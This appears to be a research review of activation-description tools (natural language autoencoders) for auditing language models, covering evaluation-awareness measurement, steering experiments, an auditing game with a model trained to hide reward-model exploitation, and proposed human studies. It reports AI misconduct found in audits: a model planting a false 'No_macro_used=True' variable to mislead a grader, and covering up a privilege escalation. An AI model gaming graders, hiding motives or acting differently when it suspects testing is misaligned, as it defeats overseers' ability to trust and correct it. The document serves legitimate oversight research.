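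Even a confirmed hypothesis may not have come from the activation. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took four behaviours from the NLA paper, including the calculator case and the couplet, and described each one to Claude Opus without giving the cause. In every case, Opus could guess the cause the NLA had suggested. The verbalizer may also have partly guessed its explanation about 491. The comparison is imperfect because Opus was given a summary of the whole behaviour, while the verbalizer was given one activation at a time.

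### Measuring suspicion of a test

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls, and generated a description for each. A grader model then judged whether each description showed that the model was aware of a test. A transcript counted as aware if the grader marked at least one description. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader. A separate grader looked for suspicion in what the model itself wrote.

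The researchers compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with ordinary traffic. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as showing awareness of being tested, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Only in the blackmail evaluation did the model write this in more than 5% of transcripts. Anthropic's summary gives awareness rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

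The rate was under 1% for claude.ai conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training. The grader marked two of 50 internal transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. As a further control, the researchers included deployment traffic that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, since its subject matter can resemble an alignment test. Rates on this traffic were also low.

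The 4% rate in the Claude Code transcripts (2 of 50) is an approximate noise floor. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluations with rates only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. A rate of 26% is much harder to explain as noise.

The controls also test the grader more strictly than the hand grading does. If the grader wrongly marked 3% of ordinary descriptions, 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%, of ordinary transcripts would count as aware. The actual figure was far lower, so the grader must rarely make that mistake on ordinary text.

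To steer the model, the researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. They added or subtracted this vector at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average activation length at the model's middle layer. On all six evaluations they sampled, adding the vector raised the rate of measured awareness and subtracting it lowered the rate. This held even for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of multiple-choice questions on which the model never wrote about a test.

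They also reanalysed transcripts from nine alignment evaluations in the original audit, where steering strength ranged from 0 to −0.1. In six, the model showed almost no awareness to begin with. In the other three, both measured and written awareness fell steadily as the steering became stronger.

Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. For example, a GPQA chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be noise and some of the original rates were already too low to fall much.

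All three manipulations moved the rates in the predicted direction, but the rates are useful only for comparing conditions. They depend on an arbitrary rule that one marked description in 50 is enough, so a rate of 16% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 16% of the time. If every description had the same independent chance of being marked, a rate of 16% with 50 tokens would become 3% with 10 tokens and 50% with 200.

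The measure can also be too low, as it was in the blackmail evaluation. The randomly chosen tokens mostly missed the passage about a test, and even the descriptions beside that passage didn't mention one. A low rate on another evaluation therefore can't show that the model didn't suspect it was being tested.

Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation would take much less compute. The researchers prefer the NLA because a follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and combine clues it had not combined at the time, and because a deceptive model might lie. They speculate that a verbalizer with only one activation is less able to draw new inferences, and suggest that it may report honestly because its training rewards a full account of the activation. Šekrst and Geld reply that a full account can still identify a state completely without correctly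 stating what it does.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld divide a description into clauses that identify an activation and clauses that characterise it by stating what it does. In their example, one clause identifies a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and another characterises it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor can use those words to work out which activation to rebuild. The clause about softening bad news may add nothing to the reconstruction. If it does move the vector closer to the original, it counts in the description's favour whether or not it is true.

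Someone could replace that clause with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The score would change only as much as the new wording moved the vector, so a false clause that left the vector equally close would score equally well.

"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model gets from the question to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only Texas from each phrase, both would get the same score.

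The experiments on individual claims don't test claims about the model's internal reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims and measured the reconstruction again, but all the claims were about the text. Dingeto judges whether a claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly leaves out whether it describes the model's later computation.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the awareness study found a state that tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they deny that it established what the state is. They argue that a state encoding how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the same manipulations in the same way.

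Some of the grader's decisions strengthen their case. For example, it counted "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" as a sign of awareness, but a model could recognise that style in a student's homework without suspecting that anyone was testing it.

Other methods have the same ambiguity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate evaluation examples from deployment examples in every model it covers. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7, meaning that a random evaluation example scored higher than a random deployment example more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes partly separated the two even in base models, which have learned only to continue text, and did better after supervised fine-tuning. A base model has not yet learned the role of an assistant that somebody might test, so at least part of this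 signal is probably recognition of a type of text.

A direction that seems to represent evaluation awareness can also be specific to one benchmark. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether directions derived from contrasting prompts could predict when a model would output a particular marker. One direction scored 0.931 on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, but its median across four benchmarks was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. The best trained probe had a median of 0.661. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' steering vector also comes from contrasting prompts, so it may capture something narrower or broader than a belief about being tested.

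Šekrst and Geld apply the same objection to the reward experiment. The vector made by changing "reward" to "penalty" carries the content of the edit, and the model may respond to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers incur a penalty. The state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs.

### How far the interventions answer the objection

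The best reply comes from the steering part of the awareness study, which kept the prompts the same. Subtracting the vector lowered measured awareness while every lettered option and contrived detail was still in the text, so the prompt's format can't by itself explain the change. Adding and subtracting the vector had opposite effects, which also makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. The descriptions seem to respond to something closely related to the model having read that it is in a test, but this could still be a general sense of artificiality, which a statement about testing would also produce.

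The flagged traffic also weakens the explanation that the descriptions mention tests whenever a conversation is hostile or dangerous. If they did, harmful requests from real users should have had high rates of such mentions too.

In the reward experiment, changing the consequence for even numbers changed how Opus 4.6 answered a request for an odd number, which suggests that the steered information influences the choice. But the random vector doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Opus 4.6 gives odd numbers when there is no reward, so steering that only obscured the information about the reward would have the same result as steering that turned the reward into a penalty.

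Trying two other user requests with the same code and steering vector would help distinguish between these interpretations.

| What the steering did | "Give me any integer" | "Name a number that would lose points" |
|---|---|---|
| Told the model that even numbers lose points | Fewer even numbers than without the code | An even number |
| Blurred the information about the reward | About as many even numbers as without the code | No consistent pattern |
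| Pushed the model towards odd outputs | Fewer even numbers than without the code | An odd number |

The request for a losing number should produce a different result under each reading. The results might be hard to interpret, because the code is still in the prompt and contains no penalty, so the request for any integer is a useful second check. Neither request distinguishes a belief about the reward from a representation of the instructions. To test that distinction, the researcher could add a sentence saying that the code belongs to another system and has no effect here. A belief about the reward should then weaken, while a state that only represents the text should stay much the same.

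Testing for evaluation awareness requires varying the prompt's formatting separately from the evidence that it is a test. The realism edits change both, because they remove the lettered options and add a plausible reason for asking. One new prompt could be a multiple-choice question pasted in by a student who explains that it is from a practice sheet. Another could be an ordinary office task in which one of the files contains a note from the team running the evaluation. The descriptions should mention a test more often for the office task if they reflect suspicion, and more often for the student's question if they reflect formatting.

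Showing what an internal state responds to would not establish how it affects the model's behavior. To test that effect, a researcher could take a description containing "safety evaluation", change only that phrase to "real customer request", and steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructed activations. For comparison, they could make a second vector by changing only the words about format, and a third from an unrelated edit that changes the reconstruction by a similar amount. They would then measure a behavior that should depend on whether the model suspects a test, such as how often it takes a destructive action. If only the first edit changed that rate, the result would support the claim about suspicion but not the claim about format.

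The method is limited in the cases auditors worry about most. If a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the steering won't change its behaviour. Šekrst and Geld make a related criticism of the advice to treat descriptions as hypotheses and verify them by other means. They argue that this works well for ordinary behaviour, but that with hidden objectives and strategic deception in a production model, there is no known truth to check against.

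A claim about the model's internal reasoning would earn credit in proportion to how many of its predictions about interventions come true, without needing a single decisive experiment. Until then, the tool would label the claim a hypothesis and display it in a separate field from the identifying content. Beside it, the tool would report the rate of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of how often such hypotheses are wrong. Using that rate as a minimum assumes that claims about processing are at least as unreliable as claims about the text, which is plausible but unproven.

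### Claims about causes

Some claims about the model can be checked against a known answer. To find out whether a hint caused a mistake, a researcher can remove the hint and ask again. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by giving Qwen3-8B a prompt with 30 multiple-choice questions that had a black square beside the correct option, followed by a final question with the square beside a wrong one. They counted the model as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer with and without the square. They kept only questions where at least four out of five samples agreed, which left 438 of each type, matched for difficulty.

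A judge then read the NLA's description at the final square and estimated the chance that the hint had influenced the answer. This is the test where neither training past the early steps nor wider inputs helped. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same difficulty with a much wider range of behaviours. They built a pipeline in which an agent looks for unexpected responses and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`, and it gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error occurred in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused it.

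The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Claude could make up to five requests for NLA descriptions, each covering up to 32 tokens. The descriptions changed some of its answers, but overall it did no better than with the transcript alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Activation oracles and SAEs didn't help either.

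The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, a judge found that the NLA's output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. Opus 4.8 had to infer the cause from hints, such as a concept appearing near the tokens where the behaviour occurred.

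Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the causal relationship may not be in the activations, in which case finding it would require looking at the model's weights or circuits. It may also be there but go unreported by current tools, or the tools may need better prompting. Missing the relationship hardly matters for a misleading parameter name, because anyone with access to the model can rename the parameter and count the errors. It matters more for testing whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested, since no equally clean edit removes the suspicion and leaves everything else in place.

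## Finding out whether the tool helps its users

Someone auditing a model already has the transcript, so even an accurate description may only tell them what they could have worked out by reading the transcript. Finding out whether a viewer helps means answering three questions, each with a different comparison.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Are the descriptions informative? | Answers based on the descriptions alone, against guessing |
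| Do they add anything to the transcript? | Answers based on the transcript and descriptions, against answers based on the transcript alone |
| Do people or agents reach better conclusions with the tool? | Whole investigations with the tool, against whole investigations without it |

Many published tests measure only whether the descriptions are informative. Lek and colleagues' judge, for example, answered 79% to 86% of questions correctly from the descriptions alone, but the questions were about a text that any auditor could read. The usual objection, which Torrielli and colleagues call text inversion, is that a model trained to predict the text near an activation can answer questions by reconstructing that text. Other researchers found that a model with no access to the target's activations could do well on the datasets used to test earlier methods of this kind.

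Some tools fail even the easier test. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, an oracle read the tokens just before a response and predicted which of two answers the model would give. Its AUROC was 0.55, where random guessing would score 0.5.

The taboo models are the clearest case of descriptions adding information that isn't in the text. The secret word is missing from the transcript, and descriptions of identical text named different words for different versions of the model. But researchers put those secrets into the models by fine-tuning, and results for naturally occurring behaviour are much weaker.

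### Comparisons with the transcript alone

Bazzani and Mossing looked for facts that a model uses but can't report. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the first language of someone writing an essay in English. These facts could help a model predict the next word, but developers probably don't train an assistant to state them. They used 901 blog posts, 996 book excerpts and 849 essays, and removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

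Qwen3-8B then guessed each fact twice for each of 32 wordings of the question, once from the document and once from NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

This shows that the descriptions can help a reader as weak as Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the descriptions could add less. Bazzani and Mossing conclude that the evaluation won't transfer to audits of models as capable as Opus 4.8, because such models can report these facts themselves. Anyone auditing such a model would need to find other facts that it uses but can't state. Auditors of weaker models such as Qwen can also skip the descriptions and give the transcripts to Opus.

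Even for Qwen, the gain may not come entirely from the activations. The verbalizer's warm start trained it on notes by Claude Sonnet 4.6 about which features of a text matter most for predicting what comes next. That training may have made it better at interpreting text than the original Qwen. A useful control would be a copy of Qwen3-8B trained to write the same kind of notes from the text alone.

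The hint evaluation tests whether the judge can tell if the model would have answered correctly without the misleading black square, which the transcript doesn't show. The judge reads the description at the final square along with 48 others, each labelled to show whether the hint had influenced the answer, so it can learn which phrases tend to accompany influence. This is a good design for testing what descriptions add, but it is one of the evaluations where neither longer training nor wider inputs improved the results.

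The fabrication evaluation starts from 62 of the impossible clerical tasks. Bazzani and Mossing keep a task only if, over 24 attempts, Qwen3-8B reliably invents the missing value without disclosing that it did so. They average the activations around the invented value, sample 48 descriptions, and have Opus score each from 0 to 10 for signs of fabrication. A score of 7 or more counts as detection.

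The false-positive rate on honest transcripts was about 1%, so someone who read 100 descriptions of them would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. The detection rate also varied so much between training runs that the researchers don't use this evaluation to compare NLAs. A careful reader of the transcript could probably catch many of the inventions, because a tool fails and a licence record then appears with no source. The descriptions would be more useful for showing whether the model represented the record as invented or was confused.

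### Maths without written working

A model that answers a maths problem immediately must do any working internally, so the transcript contains only the problem and the answer. Two researchers tested whether the description at the last token before the answer reveals the missing steps. They used the released NLAs and about 900 competition problems. The results below are for Gemma-3-27B on the 123 easiest problems.

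| What the description contains | 45 correct answers | 78 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, perhaps among other numbers | 84% | 47% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% |
| At least a hint of working that could lead to the answer | 76% | 14% |
| Something resembling a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% |

Llama-3.3-70B's results were similar. The descriptions are informative, but they do worst on wrong answers, which an auditor would most want explained. Correct working is also easier to guess, because someone who recovers the problem can often supply a standard solution.

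To see how far guessing could go, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statement alone. A single imitation usually reconstructed the activation less well than the real description, but the best of ten reconstructed it equally well. So the verbalizer could have produced the apparent reasoning from its best guess at the problem.

A description seemed to explain one of Gemma's wrong answers, but Opus easily guessed the same mistake without it. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and Gemma's answer was the smallest of them. Steering with an edited description could correct the answer, but the equivalent vector from another problem also corrected it 17% of the time.

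Bazzani and Mossing run a similar test on 4,913 problems from the MATH dataset. They count a success if any of five descriptions mentions a plausible technique. The judge has the problem, the model's answer and the correct answer, so it can assess plausibility, but a technique can be plausible without being the one the model used.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues made the most direct comparison with the transcript alone, in their study of whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. Each item is a claim that an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers had already run every edit, and they labelled a claim true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by no more than 15. They left out the cases in between.

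For 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the AUROC with and without NLA descriptions was as follows.

| Model making the prediction | Transcript only | With NLA descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

Allowing more tool calls or more tokens per call made no difference. Giving Opus the descriptions of every token at once also made no difference on short transcripts, so poor token selection can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also let Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, but it didn't succeed.

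The nearly unchanged average for Opus hides two opposite effects. With the descriptions, Opus predicted more often that an edit wouldn't matter, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did matter and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

Individual cases show how a description can help or mislead. In one, a user pasted in code recovered by a decompiler, and Gemma wrongly explained an odd expression as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. Opus had to estimate the probability that Gemma would make the same mistake if it saw the expression alone. Descriptions throughout Gemma's answer mentioned optimization but never the decompiler, so Opus correctly raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72.

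In another case, a user asked about streamers' goals on Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. That default was in the transcript, but the descriptions drew Opus's attention away from it. They mentioned famous streamers, which xqc is, and Opus lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32. Changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

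Descriptions contained a clue supporting the claim for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't, so they carry some relevant information. But adding the clues to a prediction made from the transcript alone raised its AUROC by only 0.001, because nearly everything useful in them was already in the transcript.

These results don't rule out a benefit in other settings. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, so the cause was always in the text. Denamganaï argues that a tool with access to activations can outperform a reader of the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. A hidden objective is a more promising target, because the activations can then contain ideas that appear nowhere in the conversation.

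### The auditing game

An auditing game tests complete investigations. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the flaw is, and count how often the auditor finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in reward models.

Its creators first included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper in its pretraining data. The paper listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to recommending doctors. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

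The auditor was an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier paper on this game. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. It had to identify the root cause of the misbehaviour and list as many odd behaviours as possible. To win, its report had to establish that the target had knowledge of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just mention the chocolate.

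Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA and no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, ran the NLA over the response, and found the behaviour described as a known reward-model bias. The result depended on choosing a layer before the model's midpoint.

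Whether the NLA helped depended on which training data the agents could search. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often looked up "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The NLA gave them no benefit, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it almost a distraction. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the problem came from the later stages and searched mainly there, and the NLA did help them. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, so its main use was to connect a behaviour the agent had already seen with the idea behind it.

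This is the best published evidence that an NLA can improve an investigation, but at least 85% of the investigations without training data still failed. There are other reasons for caution:

- The NLA started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford documents. The verbalizer may have supplied some of that knowledge itself. An auditor wouldn't mind, since the same would happen in a real audit, but a win doesn't prove that the activation contained the information.
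- Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers extended an earlier rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals, which it had undervalued. The change is reasonable, but it means that a description mentioning a known bias can count directly towards a win.
- Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them. Agreement on those reports doesn't show how well the grader does on new ones. Even 22 agreements out of 22 on fresh reports would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 13%, as large as the effect. The low win rate without NLAs suggests that false wins are rare overall, though reports that quote NLA descriptions could be more prone to them.
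- The target really did have a hidden motivation. The win rates can't show how often the same agent would accuse an ordinary Haiku 3.5 of having one.

The game also tested agents reading text, not people using a viewer. An agent can process hundreds of descriptions without getting tired, and highlighting, dimming and column layouts don't affect it. People might dismiss absurd descriptions more easily, or they might find vivid ones harder to ignore. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

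### Use in audits before release

Anthropic has used NLAs in several pre-release model audits, which are closer to a viewer's intended use. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions prohibiting them, and put the variable `No_macro_used=True` at the top of its script. The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

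Bazzani and Mossing mention two more cases. In the first, an early version of Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a system and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions characterized the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. In the second, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes seemed to be reasoning during training about how a grader would judge it. Only the descriptions indicated this, because the prompts never mentioned grading and the model never wrote about it.

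The NLA paper also describes "answer thrashing", in which Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem even though its calculations kept producing 24. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorized the problem with a wrong answer, and they used the NLA to investigate.

None of these cases has a comparison group, so we can't tell what the auditors would have concluded without the descriptions. A script that uses a macro while declaring that it doesn't is suspicious on its own. The description adds a claim about motive, which is the hardest kind of claim to check.

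An auditor might also have thought of some explanations without the tool. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates the NLA paper, to suggest five causes for each of four behaviours from that paper. For every behaviour, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 had the most difficulty with language switching, listing the published cause, mistranslated training data, first in only three of ten attempts.

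This makes it less likely that the NLA was needed to think of the explanations, but an auditor with five guesses still has to decide which one to investigate. Karvonen and colleagues also accept that NLAs could help with scanning large numbers of transcripts for anything unusual, which their test doesn't measure. They observe that Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust interpretability tools in its safety reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5.

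Audit teams could collect better evidence with little extra work. Before opening the viewer, an auditor would write down the likely causes of the behaviour, with a probability for each. After using it, they would record which probabilities had changed and, once the investigation was over, whether the changes were in the right direction. After a few dozen audits, the team would know whether the viewer tends to improve its auditors' judgement.

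### Studies of human readers

No published controlled study seems to have tested whether people reach better conclusions with a viewer for activation descriptions. Studies of related tools mostly measure other things, such as whether users like the tool or can operate it.

The evaluation of *ConceptViz*, the search tool for SAE features, is typical. Twelve computer science students who already knew something about SAEs assessed how well each part of the interface worked and how usable the whole was. Such a study can reveal a confusing button, but not whether users leave with false beliefs about a model.

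*CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that shows which parts of a text influenced a model's output. In its user study, participants compared three explanations at a time, one by a person and two by automatic methods, and chose the one that best informed them of the model's decision logic and correctness. Their choices measure how informed they felt, so an NLA description with an invented but confidently stated quotation could do very well.

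*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) comes closer to a useful design because it varied how reliable the model was. It studied image classifiers that identify named concepts and use them to reach a decision, and participants could change the concepts to see what happened. They made more changes, and reversed more of them, when the model was inaccurate. They also said they gave little weight to the model's predictions. A similar study of viewers could test whether readers trust an inaccurate NLA less than an accurate one.

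The MIT Media Lab's study of 246 chatbot users measured whether a display made people's judgements more accurate, but the correct answers came from the same scores that the display showed. A study of NLA viewers needs correct answers that don't depend on the NLA.

A user study must also allow enough time for its participants. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people began a study in which they used five images per neuron to work out what two neurons in a vision model respond to, then predicted the neurons' responses. The two neurons took 25 minutes on average. Reading NLA descriptions is even slower. Three Claude descriptions of one activation total about 1,500 tokens and take nearly five minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so a participant who opened twelve tokens would spend almost an hour on the descriptions alone.

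### A study with three arms

A controlled study could randomly assign participants to three versions of the same task.

| Arm | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | The conversation, in the same interface without descriptions |
| Matched descriptions | The conversation and descriptions of its activations |
| Mismatched descriptions | The conversation and descriptions of other activations, presented as if they belonged to it |

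The arm with mismatched descriptions is needed because opening a description at each token may make people read more slowly and carefully. If mismatched descriptions helped as much as matched ones, the benefit would not come from the activations. If people were less accurate with mismatched descriptions than with the transcript alone, the drop would measure how easily readers can be misled.

The mismatched descriptions have to be believable. Denamganaï's result, in which descriptions from other conversations lost all 320 comparisons, suggests that participants would soon notice if a description of a recipe were attached to a conversation about trademarks. Taboo models provide much better material. Researchers can give two versions of a model the same text and swap their descriptions, so that both sets fit the conversation but only one can reveal the right secret.

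The task should have a known answer that the transcript doesn't settle. For example, the researchers could ask whether the model has a secret word and, if so, what it is. Half the cases would use a taboo model and half the unmodified original. Harder cases could use models with a hidden objective, again paired with ordinary ones. Before the study, the researchers should give only the transcripts to a strong language model and replace any case it solves, because the viewer could add little there.

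Participants in both description arms should see the same warning that the descriptions may be false, and they should learn about the deliberate mismatches after they finish. Graders shouldn't know which arm a written answer came from, so quotations from descriptions should be removed before graders read the answers.

Recruiting both novices and experienced auditors would also make sense. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and found that the explanations helped weaker models predict what would happen but misled stronger ones with confident details that were often wrong. People may show the same pattern, and an average over all participants would then hide it.

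**Hits and false alarms.** A hit is a correct report of a hidden property, and a false alarm is a report of one in an ordinary model. Researchers need both, because a viewer that makes people more suspicious will increase hits even if it tells them nothing. A standard way to combine the two rates is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. Suppose readers of the transcript alone have a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Their d′ is 0.52 + 0.84 = 1.36. If viewer users have rates of 85% and 45%, their d′ is 1.04 + 0.13 = 1.17. They catch more of the altered models but are worse at telling them from ordinary ones.

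The transcript-only group will probably finish first, so the researchers should record how long each person takes and give everyone the same time limit. Otherwise, people with the tool might do better only because they spent longer investigating.

Before seeing the answer, participants state their confidence as a probability that the model has a hidden property. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the model has the property, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the model has no hidden property, an answer of 90% scores 0.81 and an answer of 60% scores 0.36. The viewer could do harm without changing the number of correct answers, by making people more confident in their wrong ones.

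### How many runs it would take

Small studies will usually miss an effect like the one in the auditing game. Suppose the true success rates are 13% with the tool and 3% without it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number of runs in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.13 and p₂ = 0.03, this gives

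n = 7.84 × (0.1131 + 0.0291) / 0.01 ≈ 110

At that size, the expected counts are about 14 successes in one arm and 3 in the other. Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative and suited to small counts, would need about 135 runs per arm. With 20 runs per arm, it would detect the difference about 6% of the time, so a null result would be almost no evidence against a difference.

For agents, 110 runs per arm is mostly a question of money. For people, three arms of 110 one-hour investigations come to 330 hours before any recruitment or training. Giving each person several cases reduces the number of participants, but one person's results tend to resemble each other, which increases the number of runs. If each person does m cases in the same arm and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

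1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each participant investigates six cases and the correlation between results from the same participant is 0.1, the required number of investigations increases by a factor of 1.5. Each of the three arms would then need 165 investigations, or about 28 people, for a total of 84 people.

Choosing easier cases doesn't automatically reduce the size of the study. Distinguishing success rates of 50% and 70% takes about 90 runs per arm, while distinguishing 50% from 80% takes about 36. The researchers should run agents through all three arms first. If agents don't do better with matched descriptions than with mismatched ones, the researchers should look for better cases or a better NLA before asking 84 people to read descriptions for six hours.
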